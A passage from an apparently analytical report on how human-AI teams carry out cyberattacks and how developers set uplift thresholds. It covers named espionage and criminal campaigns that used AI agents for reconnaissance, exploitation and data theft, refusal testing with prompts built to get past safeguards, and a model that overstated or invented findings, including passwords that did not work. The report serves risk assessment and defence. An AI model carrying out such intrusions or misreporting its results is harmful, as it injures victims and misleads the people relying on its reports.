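| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002, espionage | building the attack framework, choosing targets, checking findings, approving escalation and data theft | reconnaissance, finding and exploiting weaknesses, spreading through networks, collecting and sorting data | not described |
| FortiGate campaign, suspected crime for profit | running standard tools, passing results to the AI | planning, writing tools, suggesting commands | exploiting anything but the easiest weaknesses, adapting when a plan failed |
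| GTG-20006, espionage | choosing each target, refining the automated workflows | building tools, running phishing infrastructure, parts of the intrusions, extracting data | not described |
| GTG-10007, espionage | developing the workflows, using their results, directing some intrusions | reconnaissance, searching for unknown weaknesses, writing exploits, collecting information | not described |

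The last column is mostly empty because Anthropic says little about what stopped these attackers. AWS had this information because it found the attacker's notes, which recorded failures.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of the requests that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, reports four to six human decision points in the campaign.

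Anthropic gives example times for two parts of the attack. In the first, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In the second, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours taking data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If each target needed both sequences once, an operator would spend 7 to 30 minutes per target and could handle at least 80 targets in a 40-hour week. The group had about 30 targets, so these reviews probably did not limit the size of the campaign.

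The 80–90% estimate is harder to interpret, because Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework around the model, and that this was the hardest part. It isn't clear whether the estimate includes this work. If the AI worked for 85 hours and people for 15, counting another 100 hours that people spent building the framework would lower the AI's share from 85% to 42.5%. But the group had to build the framework only once, so the building time per target falls with each target it adds.

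Counting techniques instead of hours has its own bias, because it understates the person's part. In MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, 22 of the 26 entries describe something the group used Claude Code to do, and three of the other four are preparations, such as obtaining tools. But the catalogue lists technical actions, so it has no separate entries for choosing a target or approving the next stage. The page also seems to rest on Anthropic's own account, so it doesn't independently confirm how the work was divided.

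### Doubts about how autonomous the AI was

Several security researchers doubted the claim of autonomy. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces that defenders can search for) and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as marketing, and that Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Tentler also wanted to see logs before accepting the claim.

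Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she said on LinkedIn that outsiders still didn't know which tasks the AI had sped up, which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to step in. Her point matters most for uplift, because the right baseline is a person with ordinary hacking software. If a standard scanner would have mapped the network just as well, the AI added little by completing that leaf of the attack tree.

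Klein estimates that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If the AI did 80–90% of what people would otherwise have had to do, the same human effort would be enough for five to ten times as many attacks, which is roughly consistent with his estimate. But both figures come from Anthropic, and some of the AI's work may have been wasted or easy to automate by other means.

### Steps people had to do and steps they kept

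A person doing a step in an attack is evidence of substitution only if the AI could not have done that step well enough. Attackers may also do a step themselves to keep control of it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the attack would have failed if nobody had done the step.

For GTG-1002, checking the AI's findings passes this test most clearly. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Someone had to verify the results, which is the extra leaf discussed earlier. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Building the framework probably passes too, since Klein says it needed a person, although nobody reports whether the group tried to leave it to the AI.

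The human operators chose the targets themselves mostly to keep control of that decision. An AI can pick an organisation from a list, but the group wanted intelligence from particular organisations.

The approvals are harder to classify. An operator who reviewed a finding before letting the AI exploit it could have been checking for mistakes or deciding whether the target was worth the risk of discovery. Anthropic's figure of two to ten minutes includes time spent on both. Counting every human step as an AI weakness would therefore overstate the evidence for hybrid attack trees, because in some steps the operator only gave the AI permission to proceed.

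Later events suggest that the approvals were not technically necessary, at least for newer models. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. In July, AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and *BlueSTAR* describes the intrusion as end to end. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal, GTG-50020, whose agents looked for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision. These cases don't show that the model of September 2025 could have managed without approvals, and nobody reports how often such attacks succeed with and without a person checking.

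The two human steps that look like substitution for missing AI skills, building an attack framework and recognising a false result, both require expertise. GTG-1002 had people who could do both. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind, but the campaign is evidence only about a well-resourced group.

### When neither can do the hard step

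The FortiGate campaign had a weaker operator, whose own technical ability AWS rates as low to medium. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this Russian-speaking individual or small group used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so the operator did not need to exploit a flaw in the firewall.

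Once inside a network, the operator often got stuck. The AI wrote technically accurate instructions, but the operator couldn't adapt them when the network differed from the plan, and couldn't repair an exploit that failed. The notes that AWS found describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". In the terms of the four-leaf tree, the step after entry was weak for the AI and for the operator, so dividing the work differently would not have helped. (An expert with the same AI services might have done it. "Neither" describes this particular team, and part of the problem was the handover, since a person who doesn't understand the AI's instructions can't tell it what went wrong.)

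The operator responded by leaving well-defended networks for easier ones. This changes the root of the attack tree from "steal data from organisation X", which the missing step blocks, to "steal data from any organisation", which is an OR node with one child for each possible victim. Each child is an AND node of the steps needed at that organisation, and some organisations don't require the missing step.

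Suppose that 95% of organisations have a defence that neither the operator nor the AI can get past, and that the team succeeds against 10% of the rest. Its chance against an organisation picked at random is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5%. If it tries 1,000 organisations and the attempts are independent, it can expect five successes, and its chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

The team still has no chance against any of the well-defended organisations. A developer who tested the AI only on networks with that defence would correctly find that the team fails every time, but would miss the five successes.

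The first premise of the inability argument can also fail when the attacker doesn't need a particular victim. Every route into a well-defended organisation may require step L, but an attacker who will accept any victim may be able to cause the harm without it.

The AI matters here because it reduces the human work each attempt takes. In the example, the team needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That would take 600 hours if each attempt took an hour of human work, but only ten hours if each took a minute. AWS likewise thinks the operator's advantage came from efficiency and scale rather than skill. The figure of 600 assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. This assumption would fail if many victims shared the same defence, because a single software update could then protect them all.

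The count of 600 devices overstates how many attacks succeeded, because getting into a firewall completes only the entry leaf. Some of the devices also seem to have belonged to the same organisation. AWS reports deeper intrusions at "multiple" organisations but gives no number. Some of these intrusions looked like preparation for ransomware, but AWS does not report that the operator deployed any.

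An attacker who needs one particular victim gets little from this kind of OR node. GTG-50020 stole access keys from an AI vendor and then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. But its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says it tried more than a dozen avenues and failed. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it is describing its own defences. Still, the two cases fit the tree. An attacker who wants money from anybody can move on to easier victims, while a spy who wants one ministry's documents has to get past that ministry's defences or find another holder of the documents.

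### Which steps attackers usually give to an AI

Finding out which steps attackers usually hand over to AI requires data from many cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

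Most of these attackers used the AI to prepare. About 69% used it to develop capabilities, usually malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to develop capabilities fell by 12% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Its use grew in steps that usually come after the attacker has got in, rising by 8.9% for looking up accounts and by 6.2% for taking data out automatically. These changes are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

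In the other 93.5% of cases, attackers may have done the lateral movement themselves, used ordinary software, or never got into a network at all. An account's history shows which leaves the attacker gave to Claude, but not who did the rest or whether anyone did. The study therefore describes the AI's part of a hybrid attack tree much better than the person's.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may have contributed.

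Guru and colleagues added the score's three parts because multiplying them would give zero to an account that wrote working malware but had no known victim, and they wanted their detection systems to notice such an account early. Adding is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it is the wrong rule for an AND node, where strength at one step can't make up for failure at another. They also note that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. So the rise from 33% to 56% shows more worrying use of the model, but it doesn't measure uplift.

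Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. They infer that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets. That would agree with Murray and colleagues' estimates, but the score measures uplift only indirectly.

GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework, which let the AI chain one stage to the next. In a hybrid attack tree, the framework changes the number of handovers but not the leaves. A person who relays every step of a 30-step attack to and from a chatbot makes 60 handovers. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, all 60 succeed about 5% of the time. With a person stepping in at only five decision points, there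 are ten handovers, and all ten succeed about 60% of the time.

### The division of work in 2026

According to Anthropic, by September 2026 criminals, a hacktivist and several espionage groups were using AI in much the same way as GTG-1002. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

In the two espionage cases in the table, the human work shifted away from individual steps. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations. A person made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the workflows that the AI followed. The human role resembled that of operator C, the expert who left most of the work to the AI, except that some of the human work went into improving workflows the group could reuse on later targets.

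GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used AI to search network equipment for unknown weaknesses, a step that usually needs a trained specialist. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible weaknesses in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but they studied in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The AI searched for targets around the world, while the group concentrated its hands-on work on victims in China, for reasons Anthropic doesn't give.

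More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. An assessor who looked only for attacks that the AI ran by itself would have missed some of the worst ones.

Anthropic's report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. It gives many such results, including one case in which an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But it doesn't give a comparable time for the same or a similar attacker working without AI, so readers can't tell whether AI saved an hour or several weeks.

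### What the companies could see

All these accounts depend on somebody having noticed the attack. Anthropic warns that its September cases are the most notable misuse it found rather than typical examples, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gives no figures for the overall scale. The cases can therefore show that a division of work is possible, but not how common it is. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, says the public knows about them only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them, and that companies will stop doing so without incentives or a legal duty.

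An AI company also sees only the steps that attackers give to its own models. Anthropic, for example, doesn't see what attackers do by hand, with another company's model or with a model on their own computers. A skilled intruder who does the hard step alone and uses Claude only for routine programming might leave nothing suspicious for Anthropic to find. AI companies may therefore be least likely to recognise attacks in which a person makes up for a weak AI at the decisive step. AWS could see the failures and the use of several AI services in the FortiGate campaign, but only because the operator had carelessly left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

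The most serious gap in these cases is the lack of a comparison group to show what the operators would have achieved without AI. RAND's trial had one, but it involved no real victims. If the FortiGate operator would have reached 300 devices without AI, then AI doubled the number, but if the operator would have reached only six, AI multiplied it by 100. AWS believes that this scale would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, which suggests a large multiple, but it doesn't report what the operator had achieved before using AI.

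## Setting uplift thresholds for human-AI teams

A developer deciding whether to release a model has only test results and estimates, because records of real attacks come too late. The developer needs a rule for when these are serious enough to call for safeguards. Operators A, B and C from the four-leaf tree show how much the decision to add safeguards depends on the rule.

### Four rules applied to three operators

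The AI in that example is good at three leaves but succeeds at the local step only 5% of the time. A developer might restrict such a model under any of these rules (the cut-offs are arbitrary):

- Weakest leaf: the AI succeeds at every leaf at least half the time.
- Success level: the AI raises an operator's chance of completing the attack to 10% or more.
- Ratio: the AI multiplies an operator's success rate by at least five.
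- Volume: the AI multiplies the number of attacks an operator can attempt per hour of their own work by at least five.

| Rule | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest leaf | clear | clear | clear |
| Success level | restrict (0.9% to 38.9%) | clear (0.075% to 3.2%) | clear (58% before and after) |
| Ratio | restrict (43) | restrict (43) | clear (1) |
| Volume | depends on hours saved | depends on hours saved | restrict (10) |

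The weakest-leaf rule, which turns the inability argument into a threshold, gives the same answer for all three because it leaves out the operator.

The success-level rule counts only operator A because it requires a rise to 10%. If the developer checked only whether the team reaches 10%, operator C would count too, although C reaches 58% without help. The ratio rule counts both A and B, even though B still fails 97% of the time. If the steps are fully dependent, the ratio rule no longer counts B, while the success-level rule still counts only A.

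Only the volume rule flags the expert, who gains time rather than skill. The example gives no working hours for A and B, so it is unclear whether the rule flags them too. A developer could instead count *successful* attacks per hour. That rule would flag all three operators, unless the AI somehow made A and B more than eight times slower. But it takes the most work to apply, because the developer has to measure how often several kinds of people succeed at whole attacks and how long they work on them.

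To turn a phrase like "fivefold uplift" into a threshold, the developer has to name the operator, the baseline and the quantity. For example, a tester could check whether a model meets this condition, in which the numbers are invented: "The model must not enable an OC3 group to complete more than 20 attacks per 1,000 hours of work, if the same group completes five with the tools available in 2025."

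Other industries have thresholds of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites US aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

### What OpenAI's thresholds count

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are much less specific. According to Murray and colleagues, such frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, assign safeguards to each, and use tests to check whether a model has reached them. They do not set thresholds for the risk itself, which also depends on the attacker, the target and the path to harm.

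Whether a threshold covers human-AI teams depends on its wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The thresholds generally cover both what a model could "help someone do" and what it could do on its own. This wording is worth reading closely because OpenAI has since rated a model at the highest level on its scale.

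Under the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

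The framework's threshold for biological and chemical weapons makes a useful comparison:

| OpenAI threshold | Operator | Baseline | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber, High | not named | "existing" bottlenecks, with no date | remove bottlenecks to scaling |
| Cyber, Critical | none needed for each step | not named | attack hardened systems in new ways |
| Biological and chemical, High | a novice with a basic relevant technical background | tools available in 2021 | give meaningful help in creating a known threat |

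The biological threshold names an operator and a baseline, though "meaningful" leaves the quantity open. The cyber thresholds name neither.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High cyber threshold requires "automating", when AI might give people an enormous boost before it automates anything. This reading may be too strict, because the framework says "including by automating", so a model that removed a bottleneck by helping an expert could arguably qualify. OpenAI has also described the level more loosely. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that a High model could eventually *assist* with tasks such as complex intrusions. But an evaluator who tests only for the two kinds of automation could miss operator C.

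OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering human-AI teams, because its definition of cyber risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### Can one missing skill clear a model?

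A model can reach the High threshold by either of two routes, so it can fail at one step and still qualify. A model that automates discovery and exploitation qualifies even if it can't do the local step in the four-leaf tree. But a model that is excellent at discovery and fails at exploitation qualifies by neither route, even though it would provide the help an exploitation specialist needs.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives more detail on how the company assesses whether a model reaches High. It covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated below High for cybersecurity. OpenAI looked at past incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It then chose a benchmark for each skill.

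If all three skills are necessary, they are leaves under an AND node, but lacking one is not enough to clear a model, because its human operators may have that skill. People presumably supplied most of the skill in those incidents, so the finding covers what the attackers needed in total, not what an AI would have to contribute. An experienced criminal group that already operates consistently may need only the first two skills from a model.

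OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmarks also have gaps. Its capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, one benchmark covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are easier than hardened targets. The Preparedness Framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users could get out of a model. Even so, if a model's automated scores stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model isn't High and recommend no further action. The procedure does not require a test with people who have the skill the model lacks.

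The framework's discussion of safeguards does separate an AI acting alone from people using it. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a possible argument that a *misaligned model* will not cause severe harm, but not among the arguments about malicious users, which rely on refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted people. A developer who also applied this distinction when rating models would avoid the faulty step in the inability argument.

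### When a model can do nearly every step

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. The rating used the 2025 definition from the Preparedness Framework, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

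OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on an exploit development benchmark. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those problems in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

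Outside testing gives a more uneven picture. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks and in vulnerability research, but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that misuse could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. (The two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened".)

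So even a Critical model can have a comparatively weak leaf, but a person who takes over that leaf now adds less. If Astra's scores were its success rates in an actual attack, which is a big assumption, someone who never failed at evasion would multiply the team's success rate by at most about 1.9, from 52% to 100%. In the four-leaf tree, by contrast, supplying the local step multiplied the AI's success rate by about 20.

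The same change occurs if the AI in the four-leaf tree improves from 5% to 80% at the local step. Operators A and B then both succeed 51.8% of the time because the AI is better than they are at every leaf, so their own skills no longer affect the result. If operator C also hands the local step to the AI and spends an hour supervising it, an attempt takes four hours instead of eight. Expected successes in 80 hours rise from 5.8 to 10.4, even though each attempt is slightly less likely to succeed.

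For a model like this, a threshold that sorts operators by technical skill is less informative. Their money, their choice of targets and the version of the model they can use matter more. The developer can no longer make the inability argument and has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the framework requires safeguards even when the company uses Astra internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

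For an attacker, a step that a model refuses is much like a step that it can't do. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In one set of tests with prompts designed to get past refusals, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if someone else can do a step that the model refuses, the refusal doesn't block the attack, and the model's help with the other steps still counts. A developer who tests refusals one step at a time can therefore make the same mistake as one who tests capabilities that way.

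### SaferAI's risk models

The closest thing to a working threshold for teams is the set of nine risk models by Murray and colleagues, which SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published in December 2025. The models express risk as expected damage in dollars per year.

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack:

- phishing by amateurs (OC1)
- data breaches by OC2 operations
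- the sale of access to networks, also at OC2
- denial of service at OC3
- ransomware at OC3, against small companies
- ransomware at OC3, against large companies
- sabotage of small infrastructure facilities at OC4
- sabotage of large infrastructure facilities at OC4
- espionage at OC5

The pairs for ransomware and sabotage are there to show target uplift.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated how often the attacker would succeed at each necessary tactic without AI. They used incident data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. They sometimes set the success rate for preparatory tactics to 100%, reasoning that an attacker who can't prepare never starts. Failures in preparation then reduce the number of attempts instead of the success rate.

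Estimators then re-estimated these values for attackers with AI, using two benchmarks to measure the AI's capability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for the AI to detect, exploit or patch. The hardest task an AI can solve represents its general level. For example, an estimator might judge that attackers with an AI at that level succeed at initial access 50% of the time instead of 30%.

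Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates for the other scenarios, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. Each estimator gave a range as well as a best guess. The researchers turned these into probability distributions and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every factor and calculates the resulting damage. An assessor can use the resulting distribution of annual damage to find the chance that damage exceeds a given sum.

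Some tactics split into techniques, which combine in one of three ways. With AND, the attacker has to succeed at all of them. With OR, any one is enough and the attacker can try them all. With CHOICE, any one is enough but the attacker can try only one. If two independent techniques work 50% and 40% of the time, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time with AND and 70% with OR. With CHOICE, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time if they always pick the better technique, or 45% if they pick at random. Leaf-wise substitution is a CHOICE between the person and the AI in which the attacker always picks the better one.

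In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The estimates rose significantly further under the assumption that AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. The tactics that gained the most were getting in, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

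The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so seven out of nine also doesn't measure how often AI helps attackers. They excluded unrealistic scenarios too, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Excluding them saves work, but a developer setting thresholds should probably look at them separately, because they are the cases in which an AI could make something possible that wasn't before.

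The volume rule depends most on estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts per attacker, and these are the weakest estimates. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the language models gave lower estimates of them than the humans did. A developer could therefore set a success-level threshold for operator A with more confidence than a volume threshold for operator C.

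### How the models account for the person's share

In these models, the attacker's own success rate applies to any tactic that AI doesn't help with. For operator A, the local step would stay at 60% instead of falling to the AI's 5%, so the whole attack would have a 38.9% chance of success rather than 3.2%. The method avoids the error in the inability argument because it measures the attacker's success with AI rather than the AI's success alone.

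Murray and colleagues also give a general reason for assessing capabilities together. A capability may pose too little risk to worry about until combined with another, or with something in the AI's surroundings that lets it do more. A person who can do a step the AI cannot has much the same effect.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so estimators have to guess how skill at hacking puzzles carries over to it. The local step in the four-leaf tree can involve contact with people, which makes it one of the harder steps to estimate from these benchmarks. The researchers describe this as a limitation.

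The second gap is that people in the same tier differ. Suppose the AI does the other three steps, and one amateur in ten can do the local step 60% of the time while the other nine never can, so that the average is 6%. If all ten attack equally often, the attacks succeed 3.9% of the time. But the nine who can't do the step have little reason to try, and if only the tenth person attacks, the success rate is 38.9%. An estimator who considers the number of attackers and the success rate separately could easily miss that they change together.

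### Chains of tactics or attack trees

Murray and colleagues considered detailed attack trees but decided that they were at the wrong level of abstraction and needed too many estimates. For example, a tree with 50 leaves, assessed for five operator tiers and three levels of AI capability, would need 750 success rates from each expert, while a chain of ten tactics would need 150. The researchers add that so many interdependent values could lead to overfitting, where a model matches the sparse data it was built on but predicts new cases badly.

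These are good reasons not to estimate the total risk from one large tree. A tree drawn for a single bank's network may also be of very little use for estimating AI's effect on other banks.

But a chain can leave out information that a developer needs about a missing skill. Suppose half of all networks have a technical detour around the local step, and the AI always gets through on those networks and never on the others. A chain gives that stage a success rate of 50%, which is correct on average. An assessor who sees only the 50% can't tell that closing the detour would stop the AI completely, or that an insider could get it through on the other half. The tree shows both, because its OR node has separate leaves for the detour and the local step, which different attackers can carry out.

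A defender of the chain can reply that the method lets the analyst split that tactic into techniques. The dispute is then mostly about how much detail to include, which depends on what the developer wants to know. A chain is enough to estimate annual damage. If the developer wants to clear a model because it fails at one tactic, it makes sense to draw a small tree for that tactic alone, showing the ways around it and who could carry out each one. Yes/no labels may be enough for that tree, so it needs far fewer estimates than the researchers feared.

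Analysts must also choose between likelihood and cost. Murray and colleagues put more weight on how likely each step is to succeed, which they think may be the more universal measure because it also applies to other kinds of risk. Rodriguez and colleagues put more weight on what each step costs. Likelihood works well for operator A, but operator C's success rate stays the same, so the analyst learns much more from cost unless someone carefully estimates the number of attempts.

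### Choosing the baseline

The same operator can have a large or a small uplift depending on what the comparison allows. With a search engine and ordinary hacking software, operator A succeeds 0.9% of the time, and the new AI raises this to 38.9%. Now suppose that A could already download an older model that succeeds at entry and data theft 80% of the time and at raising access rights 40% of the time. A's success rate with the older model is

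0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 15.4%

and the new AI improves on it only 2.5 times. Under the fivefold rule, the developer restricts the model with the first baseline and clears it with the second.

A good argument for the second baseline is that restricting a new model prevents little harm if attackers can already get most of the help elsewhere. But a developer who always compares each model with the previous one may never reach the threshold. If three successive models each multiply the success rate by 2.5, the total increase is more than 15-fold, yet a developer using this moving baseline would clear all three models under a fivefold threshold.

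A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this. OpenAI also mentions 2021 tools when explaining which risk categories it tracks, which include cybersecurity. A category qualifies only if the harm isn't yet possible at that scale, by that attacker or at that cost without frontier AI. This test is better for deciding on teams than the cyber thresholds are, because it includes both the attacker and the cost. SaferAI's baseline has no date but serves a similar purpose, since it assumes an AI that can't solve even the easiest benchmark tasks. The data only roughly fit this assumption. GPT-4o already solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, although the researchers think few attackers were using AI then.

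Under its framework, OpenAI considers other companies' models at a later stage, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may lower its own requirements, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It slows one but may not prevent it, because two companies could take turns lowering their safeguards, each claiming to be slightly stricter than the other was before.

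It seems best to report both figures. For operator A, the 43 measures how much AI as a whole has changed what they can do, and the 2.5 measures how much this release adds.

Hired help complicates both. If operator B can pay an accomplice who is as good at the local step as operator A, the pair succeeds 0.9% of the time without the AI and 38.9% with it. The ratio is still 43, but B's success rate with the AI is 12 times higher than it was without the accomplice. An evaluator will underestimate uplift if only the group without AI can hire people, and overestimate it if only the group with AI can. Both groups should get the same budget, set to fit the operator tier.

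### False alarms and missed teams

A threshold low enough to cover every team would also cover every useful tool. If a program saves operator C eight of the 80 hours, C can make 1.1 times as many attempts, and a good code editor might save as much time. Restricting such tools would also hinder defenders, who do much of the same work as attackers. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and says they may sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

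A threshold that requires the AI to do everything alone has the opposite fault. It causes few false alarms, but the developer would clear the AI in the four-leaf tree despite the uplift it gives operator A.

A model with a larger uplift ratio can also add less harm. Suppose one model raises the success rate of 100 skilled attempts a year from 10% to 50%, and another raises the success rate of 50,000 amateur attempts a year from 1% to 2%. The first adds 40 successful attacks a year and the second adds 500, but only the first meets the fivefold rule. If the damage per attack is similar, the developer should worry more about the second model.

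A developer can reduce the trade-off by setting separate thresholds for further testing and for restrictions. The testing threshold can be low, since a false alarm only leads to another test. It would be sensible to test further if the model does well at one or more steps that only specialists can do without AI. In the four-leaf tree, that step is raising access rights, where the AI succeeds 80% of the time and operator A 10%. The developer would then test the model with people who can do the steps it fails at, and restrict it only if those teams succeed too often.

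OpenAI's framework already allows for this. Its automated tests can lead to "deep dives", which may include work with human experts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company also began planning in late 2025 as though each new model could reach High capability, after its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. Acting early makes the exact position of the threshold matter less, but it also leads to more false alarms.

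The developer also has to decide how to treat uncertain results. If one of 20 teams completes the attack, the observed rate is 5%, below the 10% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if no team succeeds, the developer needs 29 teams to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. If the threshold applies to the best estimate, a small trial will often clear a dangerous model by luck. If it applies to the upper end of the interval, the developer has to pay for a larger trial or accept restrictions that may be unnecessary.
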